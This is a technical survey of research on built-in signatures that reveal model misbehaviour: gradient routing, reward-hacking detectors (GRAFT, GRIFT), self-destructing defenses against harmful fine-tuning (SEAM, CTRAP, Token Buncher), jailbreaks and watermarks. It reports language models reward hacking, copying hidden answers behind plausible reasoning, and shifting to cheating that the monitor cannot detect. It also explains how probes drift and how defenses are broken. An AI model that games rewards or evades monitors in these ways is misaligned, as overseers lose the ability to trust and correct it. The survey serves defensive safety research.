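Shan and colleagues tested six standard attacks on classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and faces. With a trapdoor for every label, they detected at least 94% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%. Adding the trapdoors, 1,283 of them in the face classifier, lowered accuracy on normal pictures by at most 1.04% on any task. Without trapdoors, the activations for attacks and normal pictures did not clearly differ, so the training had created the signature.

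Carlini (2020) later reduced the basic version's detection rate to 0% in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, and Shan and colleagues amended the defense in response.

The mathematical analysis in the trapdoor paper helps explain how both results are possible. It proves that a change whose activations resemble the trapdoor's will probably fool the classifier, but it doesn't prove that every successful change resembles the trapdoor. The 94% detection rate therefore describes only the changes that six particular searches found. A 5% false alarm rate would be too high wherever attacks are rare, because nearly all the flags would be false.

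### Gradient routing

A trapdoor marks an attack from outside. To mark something the model itself has learned, a developer can control where in the network it learns it. For each weight, the gradient shows how a small change would affect the model's error on an example, and training uses it to adjust the weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restrict which weights each example can adjust:

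1. Reserve part of the network, often by adding new neurons.
2. Label some examples of the capability that belongs there.
3. Run the whole network on every example as usual and calculate the gradients.
4. For labeled examples, block the gradients outside the reserved part, so that only this part learns from them.
5. After training, delete the reserved part to remove the capability, or keep it and watch when it becomes active.

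In the simplest version, the update to each weight is

new weight = old weight − η × m × g

where g is the gradient, η sets the size of the step, and m is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not.

The method can work even when many examples have no label. Suppose a model predicts some harmful fact with strength a + b, where a comes from the ordinary network, b comes from the reserved part, and the correct value is 1. Both a and b start at 0. Labeled examples can change only b, so b rises to 1. The model then makes no error on an unlabeled example of the same fact, so a stays at 0, and deleting b removes the fact. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. If the developer had left the labeled examples out of training, the unlabeled ones would have taught the fact to the rest of the network. In practice, labeled and unlabeled examples arrive together, so the ordinary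 network still learns some of the knowledge.

Several small experiments showed signs of absorption. In one, researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the word "California" to a single activation in the middle layers. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that activation, although nobody had routed them. In another, they removed knowledge of forests from a model trained on children's stories. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering out the labeled stories did, but it made the model worse at other stories.

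They also trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a small grid. Only some episodes gave the training program data on which of the two the agent had reached. Routing those episodes to separate "diamond" and "ghost" modules worked about as well with 5% of the squares observable as the other methods did with 30%.

### Routing during pretraining and reinforcement learning

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made the separation stricter for pretraining. Labeled examples of the unwanted knowledge update only the reserved weights. Training switches those weights off for some examples confidently classified as harmless, so the model learns to work without them. All other examples train the whole network.

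Researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the part reserved for Spanish. They measured leakage by estimating how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need in training to perform as well as the remaining network. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabeled, those 144 million tokens had the same effect on the remaining network as 965,000 tokens would have on an ordinary model, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest is tiny by current standards.

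In a second test, they removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 350 steps of further training on biology, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method. Their method needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. In its method, hazardous text updates only the router and a removable group of experts, while general text trains the other experts with the removable group switched off.

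These methods deal with knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to confine reward hacking, which a model learns from its own attempts. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to a frozen model, one of which the developer will delete. An outside monitor checks each attempt. Flagged attempts train only the set to be deleted, while unflagged attempts train both. The flag never changes the reward.

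They gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic puzzles with a flawed reward that three kinds of cheating could exploit. The monitor could detect only one kind.

| Training method | Attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Two sets of neurons, no routing, one set deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | close to 0% |

With the penalty, the model switched from the detectable kind of cheating to an undetectable kind. With GRAFT, the undetectable kinds didn't appear during training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model was already earning the reward by cheating detectably, so it had little to gain from other methods. This is encouraging for signatures in general, because it means a monitor's flags can guide training without teaching the model to avoid the monitor.

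In a larger experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on transcripts of coding tasks. Half of the transcripts contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When the prompt told the model to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that prompt, most methods led to so little cheating that the differences were unclear. Each method also had only one training run.

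The reason routing works is less certain. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled Spanish text mostly updated the reserved weights, as absorption predicts. Ward and colleagues didn't see a strong separation of this kind in exploratory tests, and they consider their evidence for absorption weak.

Routing also needs a person or tool to recognize some of the misbehavior. An independent researcher tried to avoid this by comparing a model's activations on about 20 pairs of honest and cheating solutions. The resulting direction was too imprecise for choosing which examples to route. Using it to set the starting weights of a removable adapter worked better, and deleting the adapter reduced cheating from 52.9% to 19.5%.

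### Is a located capability a reliable alarm?

Cloud and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep the reserved part and treat strong activity there as a sign that the model is using the capability. Their main experiments, like those of Shilov and Ward, instead test how the model performs after that part is removed.

Still, the deletions give some information about the detection rate. If deleting a part of the model almost eliminates the cheating, the cheating must have depended on that part. But the part could be just as active during honest work, so these results don't help estimate the false alarm rate.

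In one of the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to a reserved part of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting that part raised the model's error (its average loss per token) by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The reserved part was therefore heavily involved in processing ordinary text, and an alarm attached to it would probably have gone off constantly. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two biology texts, the increases were 0.18 on hazardous biology texts and 0.03 on ordinary text, so deletion did remove some of the targeted knowledge.

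Switching the reserved part off for harmless examples, as Shilov and colleagues do, keeps the rest of the model from relying on it. But it doesn't train the part to stay quiet when it is switched on again. A developer who wanted an alarm could leave it on for harmless examples and penalize its activity there:

L = L_task + λ × (activity of the reserved part on harmless examples)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Cloud and colleagues applied a related penalty to all the activations in the shared encoding when they trained a network to store the digits 0–4 in one half of the encoding and 5–9 in the other. A second network that received only the 5–9 half could not redraw 0–4.

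A gate or router may be easier to read than the activity of many neurons. In the diamond and ghost experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a gate to select the matching module, so a high value for "ghost" would indicate that the agent was heading for the ghost. Similarly, an overseer could record when a mixture-of-experts model uses its removable experts.

Even if a capability were perfectly separated, its use would be an ambiguous sign of misbehavior, because a doctor and someone planning an attack may need the same knowledge of viruses. Reward hacking is a less ambiguous target because the behavior itself is unwanted. But GRAFT's unflagged attempts train both sets of neurons, and Ward and colleagues warn that useful skills may end up in the set they plan to delete. Activity in that set could then accompany honest solutions too.

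The developer also has to choose between deletion and detection. Deleting the part makes the model safer but removes the alarm. One compromise is to deploy the model without the part and keep a complete copy for checking. For each answer y, the overseer could calculate

log P(y | complete copy) − log P(y | deployed model)

and investigate answers that the reserved part makes much more likely. This would still miss harmful skills that the deployed model learns later in its other weights.

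### Protecting the part that recognizes misbehavior

Routing controls where a model learns to misbehave, whereas a proposal from an online discussion would protect the model's ability to recognize misbehavior. Suppose a probe reads an internal representation that means roughly "misbehavior has happened". If training rewards cheating, the updates may change both the weights that carry out the cheating and the weights that recognize it. The proposal is to find the representation and set to zero any gradient that would pass backward through it. Training could then change the model's behavior without directly changing how the model recognizes misbehavior. The person who suggested this didn't know whether anyone had tried it.

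One difficulty is that a single weight may contribute to both functions. The gradient can travel through a language model by many paths, and blocking one protects the recognition only if no other path reaches the same weights.

Representations can also drift when nobody trains against the detector. A probe relies on activations from earlier layers, and those layers keep changing as the model learns other things. In the two-number example, suppose later training swaps the two activations, so that harmful answers now produce (1, 3) and acceptable ones (3, 1). The frozen probe, with its weights of (2, −1), now gives −1 to harmful answers and 5 to acceptable ones, so it misclassifies every answer. The activations still separate the two kinds of answer, and new weights of (−1, 2) would restore the original scores.

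A developer could deal with this kind of drift by keeping a set of labeled examples, testing the probe on them at every checkpoint and retraining it when necessary. The developer could also penalize changes to the activations on those examples during training. Both methods preserve detection only for the kinds of misbehavior in the set. GRAFT largely avoids the problem because its monitor runs outside the model on the finished text, but such a monitor can't use information represented inside the model.

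### Signatures in the update

Besides the output and the activations, a detector can examine how training on an answer would change the model's weights. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) use this to detect cheating when the written reasoning looks honest. In their math test, they hid the correct answer in the prompt as a problem number, so a model could copy it and write a plausible solution around it.

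Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

1. Choose the five layers that change the model's internal representation the most, and attach a small LoRA adapter to each.
2. For each answer, calculate the gradient that training on it would produce in the adapters, without making the update.
3. Compress the gradient to a shorter list of numbers and scale it to a standard length. This is the fingerprint.
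4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters by similarity, then inspect the 16 answers nearest each center to decide which cluster contains the cheating.

The score compares an answer's squared distance from the cheating center, d_c, with its squared distance from the honest center, d_h:

score = e^(−d_c) / (e^(−d_c) + e^(−d_h))

An answer with d_c = 0.2 and d_h = 1.0 gets a score of 0.69, so it probably involves cheating.

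Wang and colleagues identified which answers depended on the hidden hint by replacing it with a wrong one and checking whether the model still got the problem right. They used the same test for programming problems, where GRIFT's F1 score was around 80%, compared with about 60% for the next best method and 10% for a language model that read the reasoning. At most training steps in the math test, GRIFT also did better than classifiers that used activations from the same layers. The gradient may therefore contain information about cheating that a simple probe would miss, though calculating it for every answer takes more compute than running a probe.

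GRIFT became less accurate once more than 90% of the answers involved cheating, because the clustering method tends to make groups of similar size. The same tendency could also reduce accuracy when cheating is very rare, as it usually is in a deployed model.

Wang and colleagues also used the scores to choose examples for further training. They started from a partly corrupted 3-billion-parameter model, collected its correct answers and removed those that looked like cheating. The figures show how often the resulting models solved problems without depending on the hint:

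| Training | Math | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Random selection of correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Selection with GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Training with no hints available | 48.4% | 36.5% |

The improvement is real but recovers less than half of the gap to a model that never had the chance to cheat.

Weight updates can also reveal a problem with a whole training run. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* reports that the main directions of the weight changes shift much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean ones. It proposes restricting updates to directions taken from a clean run. Like a canary behavior, a large shift would alert a developer to a problem without identifying which answers were responsible.

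Both findings concern patterns that already exist in the updates. Gradient routing could be used to create such a pattern, since it determines which weights a training example can change.

### Would anyone act on the evidence?

Suppose an activation signature appears while a model is doing safety research, but nobody can see anything wrong with the work. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that the signature alone wouldn't persuade enough people to take an expensive step such as withdrawing the model. Even if the method were well tested, decision-makers would have to trust a technical reading over behavior that looks fine to them. Redwood Research expects convincing evidence to require some bad behavior that many people can understand.

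An activation signature can be useful even if it only starts an investigation. If a probe flags 100 suspicious transcripts out of a million, people can read those closely, repeat the tasks under different conditions and look for a plainly harmful action. They will either find evidence that others can understand or learn that the probe was wrong. Redwood Research accepts this use, but warns that investigators who search too hard for a damaging example might be able to make any model look misaligned.

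It also accepts that the evidence can be useful without convincing everyone. A company's staff could add precautions, or the company could commit beforehand to a specific response if a detector goes off. A built-in signature may suit such a commitment better than one found later, because the developer can publish the pattern, the threshold and the error rates on test models before anyone knows which product will trigger the detector. Critics then can't say someone chose the pattern to fit the case.

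The reply is weakest when a model's sabotage is too subtle for people to understand even after an explanation, which is also when an internal signature would be most valuable. In those cases, further investigation won't produce the behavior that Redwood Research thinks people need to see. The decision would then depend on how well the detector had done in cases that people could check, which would probably be easier.

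## Harmful fine-tuning that degrades the model's abilities

Some researchers use a loss of ability as the signature because anyone can tell when a model has stopped writing sensible sentences, while people may doubt a probe's reading. These researchers prepare a model that works normally, and keeps working after ordinary fine-tuning, but becomes useless if someone trains it toward harm.

### Blocking one harmful task

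Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, started from the problem that a developer can't recall published weights. They wanted a model that would give an attacker no advantage over starting from scratch, and they measured that advantage as

advantage = best score from the released model − best score from a random model

Both models get the same number of examples of the harmful task and the same search for good training settings. If the blocking is perfect, the advantage is zero or less.

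Their method rehearses the attack. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps. The developer then adjusts the original weights θ so that the attacker does badly while the model stays good at a desired task:

L(θ) = L_desired(θ) − (1/K) Σ L_harmful(θₖ)

Here θₖ is the copy's weights after k steps. The minus sign means training favors a starting point from which the attacker's error stays high.

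Henderson and colleagues trained a tiny version of BERT, an early language model, to identify people's professions from short biographies while blocking it from learning to identify their gender. After fine-tuning on gender, it did about as well as a model with random weights. Rehearsing 16 steps of an attacker's fine-tuning during training was enough, although the attacker could train for up to 1,000. Without the rehearsal, the blocking had no apparent effect.

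This model failed to learn one task but kept its other abilities, so an overseer would have had little to detect. Later work on larger models produced a general collapse in abilities.

### Opposing gradients in SEAM

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang et al.) proposes SEAM, a method intended to make each training step toward harmful answers also reduce the model's general competence. Let g_h be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of its error on benign ones. SEAM trains the model to lower the cosine similarity between g_h and g_b, a measure of angle that the trapdoor defense applied to activations. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

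Suppose a model had only two weights, a harmful gradient of (1, 0) and a benign gradient of (−0.8, 0.6). Both gradients have length 1, so their similarity is −0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of harmful training changes the weights by −0.1 × (1, 0) = (−0.1, 0). For a small step, each loss changes by roughly its gradient times the change in the weights:

- harmful loss: 1 × (−0.1) + 0 × 0 = −0.10
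- benign loss: (−0.8) × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0 = +0.08

The model gets better at harmful answers and worse at ordinary ones. If the benign gradient were (0.8, 0.6) instead, the same step would lower the benign loss by 0.08, so the attack would not make ordinary answers worse.

This calculation holds only near the current weights, because the gradients change as the model moves. One step also does little damage. SEAM therefore combines three terms:

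L = L_ul + α·L_up + β·L_sd

- L_ul, the unlearning term, is based on the negative of the loss on harmful answers, so training makes those answers less likely. An attacker then needs more steps to bring them back, and the damage adds up. A logarithm keeps this term from growing so large that it ruins the model.
- L_up, the utility term, is the ordinary loss on refusals that GPT-4o wrote for the same harmful requests. It teaches the model to refuse and keeps it stable.
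- L_sd is the cosine similarity, which ties the two kinds of training together.

Wang and colleagues removed the terms one at a time. Without L_up, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing. Without L_ul, the model collapsed less under attack, and without L_sd, it hardly collapsed at all. They normally set β, the weight on L_sd, to 0.01. At 0.001, one strong attack still caused a full collapse, but at 0.0001, the same attack produced a harmful model that kept most of its ability.

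The third term is expensive because it is made of gradients, so training on it requires second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes with each weight. For 7 billion weights, the full table of these, called the Hessian, would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. SEAM needs only the product of the Hessian H and a direction v, which it estimates by comparing the gradient g at two nearby points:

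Hv ≈ (g(θ + εv) − g(θ)) / ε

Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.001 and found that much larger or smaller values made the estimate inaccurate. Even with this shortcut, the term roughly triples the training time, although the developer only has to do this training once.

### What harmful training did to the model

The main tests used Llama-2 7B, prepared with 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples. Ability is the average score on four benchmarks, where guessing would score about 25. Harmfulness is a classifier's average rating of the model's answers to harmful requests, from 0 to 100. Before any attack, the SEAM model scored 50.8 on ability and the undefended model scored 51.6.

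Wang and colleagues then trained both models on 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates and repeated each run 20 times:

| Learning rate, as a multiple of the lowest | Harmfulness, undefended | Ability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2.5 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
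| 10 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the two highest rates, the SEAM model was close to guessing. Its sample answers consist of commas and words such as "to" and "the" in no order, which explains why its harmfulness was almost zero. The undefended model kept its ability at every rate, so SEAM must have caused the collapse. Training a collapsed model for 50 passes over 10,000 ordinary examples did little to repair the damage, raising its ability only from 24.5 to 25.5.

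A collapse would be a poor signature if harmless fine-tuning caused it too. After fine-tuning on grade-school math, the SEAM model scored 17.3%, compared with 18.8% for the undefended model, and the two were about equal at judging whether a review was positive. In a harder test, fine-tuning on requests that sound dangerous but aren't raised the SEAM model's ability score from 50.8 to 52.4. The false alarm rate looks low, at least for training that competent researchers set up.

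Wang and colleagues tested whether the coupling extends to new kinds of harm by preparing a model with SEAM on seven categories of harmful data and attacking it with seven others. At the highest learning rate, the SEAM model scored 0.0 for harmfulness and 26.6 for ability, compared with 77.5 and 48.9 for the undefended model. At the lowest learning rate, the SEAM model scored 11.7 for harmfulness and 49.7 for ability. The researchers count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its ability above 30, so this attack succeeded by their standard. Two of the 20 runs on four other models also met both criteria.

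One of those models, Llama 3 8B, also lost more ability from the defense itself, with its score falling from 61.5 to 55.2 before any attack. SEAM made almost no difference against one different kind of attack, which succeeded on 98% of requests with the defense and 99% without it. The coupling covers the kind of training it was built against, but we can't assume it covers other changes to the weights.

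### Mixed data leaves no visible collapse

Harmful examples may also make up a small part of an ordinary dataset. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6, while the SEAM model's stayed at 9.5. But the SEAM model's ability score was 50.8, almost the same as before the training. Its ability stayed between 50.7 and 52.6 at every harmful share Wang and colleagues tested, which doesn't support their description of a gradual loss of ability as that share grows.

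The two-weight example suggests why. If a fifth of the data is harmful, the average gradient is

0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.44, 0.48)

A step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights by (0.044, −0.048), which lowers the benign loss by 0.064 and raises the harmful loss by 0.044. Because the gradients oppose each other, the ordinary examples push the model away from harm while maintaining its abilities. This prevents the collapse that the same design causes under purely harmful training.

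Whether this is a failure depends on what the overseer wants to detect. The defense worked for an overseer worried about harmful models, since little misbehavior remained. It did not help identify customers attempting misuse, because the attempt did not noticeably reduce the model's ability. The remaining misbehavior also had no signature, and harmfulness was still more than twice the 4.0 measured after clean training. In the formula for undetected misbehavior, P(M)(1 − P(S|M)), SEAM reduced P(M) but left P(S|M) near zero. A collapse in ability is therefore good evidence of heavy harmful training, but a model that still works may also have had some harmful training.

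### Other ways to build in a collapse

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, define the collapse more directly. They train the model so that one step toward harm would make it repeat the word "error" whatever the user asks:

L = L_alignment(θ) + λ·L_collapse(θ − α·g_h)

The first term trains the model to behave normally and safely. The second measures how far the model would be from always predicting "error" after a step of size α in the harmful direction. Minimizing their sum gives a model that behaves well but would collapse toward always predicting "error" if fine-tuning moved it in that direction.

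Training on 500 harmful examples made 11.3% of the protected Gemma2-9B model's exchanges harmful, compared with 65.5% for the undefended model. With 300 examples, 2.5% of the protected model's exchanges were harmful, so the protection weakened as the harmful data grew. In a sample answer, the model writes "There are no" and then "error" repeatedly. An overseer could recognize this far more easily than a drop in benchmark scores, which can have many causes.

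*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) protects a model without simulating an attack. It trains the model to respond to harmful requests with well-written answers about something else. Asked how to bully a child online, for example, the model might describe J.K. Rowling's career. Harmful fine-tuning has to make these answers less likely, and the researchers argue that this also reduces the model's general ability because the answers are well written. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a protected Llama-2 chat model dropped from 47.0% to 29.3% after harmful fine-tuning but rose to 49.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

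This comparison gives no score for an unprotected model after the same harmful training, so we can't tell how much of the drop on MMLU comes from Chen and colleagues' method. Harmful training alone can greatly reduce a model's abilities. In *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an undefended model's score on grade-school math fell from 89.4% to 33.2% in one harmful run, though it stayed at 89.2% in another.

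Token Buncher itself protects against harmful reinforcement learning, which can work only if the model's answers vary. If a model refuses a request in every attempt, all the attempts earn the same reward and training has nothing to favor. Suppose the training program samples four answers at a time. A model that refuses 90% of the time gives at least one other answer in 34% of these groups, and one that refuses 99.9% of the time does so in only 0.4%. The method therefore rewards the model for low entropy on harmful requests. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities p of the possible next tokens are:

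H = −Σ p log p

It is zero when one token is certain.

The collapse comes from a second part of the method, which spreads 1% of the probability at random over all the tokens the model would normally not choose. This hardly affects normal use, but harmful training that moves probability away from the refusal also amplifies the random part, so the model produces gibberish.

In tests on three models with four reinforcement learning algorithms, Feng and colleagues found that at most 2% of the protected models' answers were harmful, compared with 43% to 86% for undefended ones. On exam questions reworded as malicious requests, the protected models scored 3% to 11% after the attack. Scores that low could mean that the models refused or that they collapsed. Only a collapse would be a signature, so the result is much stronger evidence of protection than of detection.

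Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, make a model's harmful answers incoherent while its other answers stay normal. As Yi and colleagues describe it, the method turns the model's internal representations of harmful text at right angles to their original direction. If the activations for a harmful passage were (1, 0), training might move them to (0, 1), where the rest of the network can't use them to continue the passage. Like a flag token, the incoherence marks a single harmful answer rather than the model as a whole, and a provider could look for sudden nonsense in the output. But the model keeps its general ability to learn, which Yi and colleagues argue is a weakness of all methods that disable only harmful knowledge. They tested two other methods of this kind, and both had lost their advantage over an undefended model after about 400 steps of harmful training.

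### A retest by competitors

Feng and colleagues also tested SEAM and CTRAP against harmful reinforcement learning, and both failed. All the older defenses they tried stopped working within 50 training steps, and SEAM models ended up nearly as harmful as undefended ones. SEAM was originally tested against training on example answers, so this failure shows a gap in its coverage more than an error in the original results.

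The findings on how much ability models lose before any attack are harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM lowered Llama-2's average ability by less than one point. In the retest, SEAM reduced a Qwen model's score on grade-school math from 89.4% to 36.4%, and CTRAP reduced its score on a harder version of MMLU from 57.2% to 27.6%. Wang and colleagues also found that SEAM reduced refusals of safe requests that sound unsafe, but in the retest a SEAM version of Ministral 8B answered only 17.6% of such requests, compared with 96.8% for the original model.

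The settings may explain some of this, since Feng and colleagues used each method's default settings, while Wang and colleagues searched for a suitable learning rate for each new model. Feng and colleagues were also promoting a rival defense and had no particular reason to tune the others well. Even so, a developer can't assume that a new model will keep nearly all of its ability after SEAM is applied. If preparing the model already removes much of its ability, a later collapse is also harder to see.

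### Ability lost by jailbroken models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it may still make the answers worse, and that drop in quality could serve as a signature that developers don't have to build in. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found widespread evidence of this drop. The researchers measured it by training models to refuse harmless questions on subjects such as math and biology, then grading the answers that jailbreaks extracted.

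The loss is much smaller in more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five scientific benchmarks. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum length. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%.

A loss of 7.7% would turn a score of 90% into about 83%, a drop nobody could notice in a single answer. The loss was larger on reasoning questions than on recall questions, and in a preliminary test on a longer task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average, so the sign may last longer in complicated work. But Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this sign when arguing that a model is safe, and if the trend has continued, newer models lose even less. SEAM's collapse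 at high learning rates was far larger because Wang and colleagues trained the model to collapse.

### Who sees the collapse?

With an open model, the person doing the fine-tuning sees the collapse, but the developer may never hear of it. The developer also can't repair or strengthen the defense after publishing the weights. A collapse can still deter misuse, much as entangled watermarks deter people from removing them because removal harms the model's performance. It deters someone only if getting around it takes more effort or money than the harmful model is worth to them. Anyone can download a fresh copy or choose a different model without this defense, so Wang and colleagues' finding that a collapsed model is very hard to restore matters less than it seems.

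In the hosted fine-tuning service that Yi and colleagues have in mind, by contrast, customers upload data and the provider trains the model and keeps it on its own servers, so the provider can test every model before a customer uses it. Suppose a healthy SEAM model answers 50.8% of benchmark questions correctly and a collapsed one 26.6%. If the provider asks 100 questions and investigates any model that gets 38 or fewer right, it will wrongly flag fewer than 1% of healthy models and miss fewer than 1% of collapsed ones. No such threshold would work for the mixed data, because data that was one-fifth harmful changed ability by 0.1 points, while entirely clean data changed it by 0.6.

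A flag from this test wouldn't prove bad intent. A customer who chooses too high a learning rate can damage a model with harmless data, and one who buys a poorly filtered dataset may set off the collapse by accident. The provider would have to look at the uploaded data to find the cause. With CTRAP, the provider could more easily rule out a high learning rate, because careless training is unlikely to make a model repeat the word "error".

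## Watermarks tied to a model's useful abilities

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies a model or its output. Companies mostly want watermarks to recognize AI-written text or to prove that someone has stolen a model, so few watermarks relate to misbehavior. But like a misbehavior signature, a watermark should be hard to remove without damaging the model. Unlike SEAM's signature, which is that the model stops working, a watermark has to be detectable while the model still works.

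### Counting favored words

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) describes a common way to watermark text, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before the model writes each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding text to choose a random part of the vocabulary. It raises the scores of those tokens a little, so the model picks them more often. The resulting text looks ordinary to a reader without the key.

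Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count how many tokens were on them:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, γ is the share of the vocabulary favored at each step, and g is the number of favored tokens in the text. Text without the watermark should contain about γT favored tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, a watermark favors half the vocabulary, and 130 of the tokens are favored. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, so z = 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Text without the watermark would score that high about once in 90,000 times. An overseer can therefore calculate the false alarm rate, but has to measure it for most other signatures.

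The score depends on length. If 65% of the tokens are favored, as in this example, z is only 2.1 for 50 tokens but 8.5 for 800.

The model also needs some freedom in its choice of words, so answers with only one correct wording can hardly carry a watermark. Adding 2 to the scores of favored words multiplies their odds by about 7.4, but an unfavored word that had a probability of 99.9% would still have 99.3%.

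### Why ordinary model watermarks come off

A watermark can also identify a model by its behavior. The owner of an image classifier might train it to label a handwritten 1 as a 9 whenever the picture has a small white square in the corner. If a competitor's classifier makes the same odd mistake, the owner has evidence of theft.

The theft in question usually doesn't involve the weights. A thief sends ordinary pictures to the classifier and trains a copy on its answers. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, used a tiny network to explain why the copy loses the watermark. The network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 if their sum is greater than 1. Its watermark is to answer 1 whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in normal use. For ordinary inputs, the copy learned

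σ(0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1)

where σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as a 1. This is almost exactly the right rule for the main task. But when x₂ is −1, the copy always answers 0, because nothing in its training data showed it the exception.

Jia and colleagues then looked at a network with 32 hidden neurons that recognized handwritten digits. Digits with the secret mark activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and mostly different ones. The network was in effect split into a large part for the task and a small part for the watermark. This is why the watermark hardly affected accuracy, and why a stolen copy could lose it without performing any worse.

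### Entangled watermarks

To prevent this, Jia and colleagues trained the network to represent marked pictures and ordinary ones in similar ways. They used the soft nearest neighbor loss, which measures how thoroughly two groups of examples mix. Here one group is the marked pictures and the other is real examples of the label the owner wants them to get, such as real 9s. For N examples with activations x at one layer,

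SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log(Aᵢ / Bᵢ)

Aᵢ = Σⱼ e^(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / τ), over the other examples j in the same group as i

Bᵢ = Σₖ e^(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / τ), over all other examples k

- |xᵢ − xⱼ|² is the squared distance between two examples. The exponential turns it into a closeness, which is 1 for identical activations and almost 0 for distant ones.
- τ, the temperature, sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. Training adjusts it.
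- Aᵢ/Bᵢ is the share of an example's total closeness that comes from its own group.
- The negative logarithm is zero when that share is 1 and grows as the share falls. Averaging it over all N examples gives the loss.

Suppose each picture had only one activation and τ were 1. The loss is almost zero if the ordinary pictures have activations of 0 and 1 and the marked ones have activations of 10 and 11, but it rises to 1.55 if the marked pictures' activations change to 0 and 1 as well.

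The full training loss is

L = L_task − κ Σ SNNL

L_task is the usual error in predicting labels. The sum covers the network's layers, and the minus sign makes training increase the mixing. A larger κ makes the watermark more durable but risks a larger loss of accuracy. κ is zero on ordinary batches, so the mixing happens only on special batches that combine marked pictures with real examples of the target label.

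The main tests used four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small color photographs (CIFAR-10) and recordings of single words (Speech Commands). The table shows how often copies of the models gave marked inputs the owner's chosen label, after subtracting the rate for models without a watermark:

| Dataset | Copy, ordinary watermark | Copy, entangled watermark | Accuracy lost by the original model, in points |
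|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3% | 65.7% | 0.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.0% | 58.1% | 0.17 |
| Speech Commands | 3.6% | 41.7% | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 18.7% | 0.41 |

Jia and colleagues also tried CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and a deeper network on the clothing pictures. They report that accuracy fell by an average of less than 0.81 percentage points across all these tests. Most of the drop comes from the deeper network, which lost 3.3 points.

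To claim ownership, the owner sends marked inputs to the suspected copy and uses a t-test to check whether it gives the chosen label more often than chance. With ten labels, chance is at most 10%. If the copy gives the chosen label more than 23% of the time, 30 queries are enough for 95% confidence, and the weak CIFAR-10 result needs just under 100. At that confidence level, an owner who tested 100 models that weren't copies could wrongly flag about five, so it would be sensible to send more queries before going to court.

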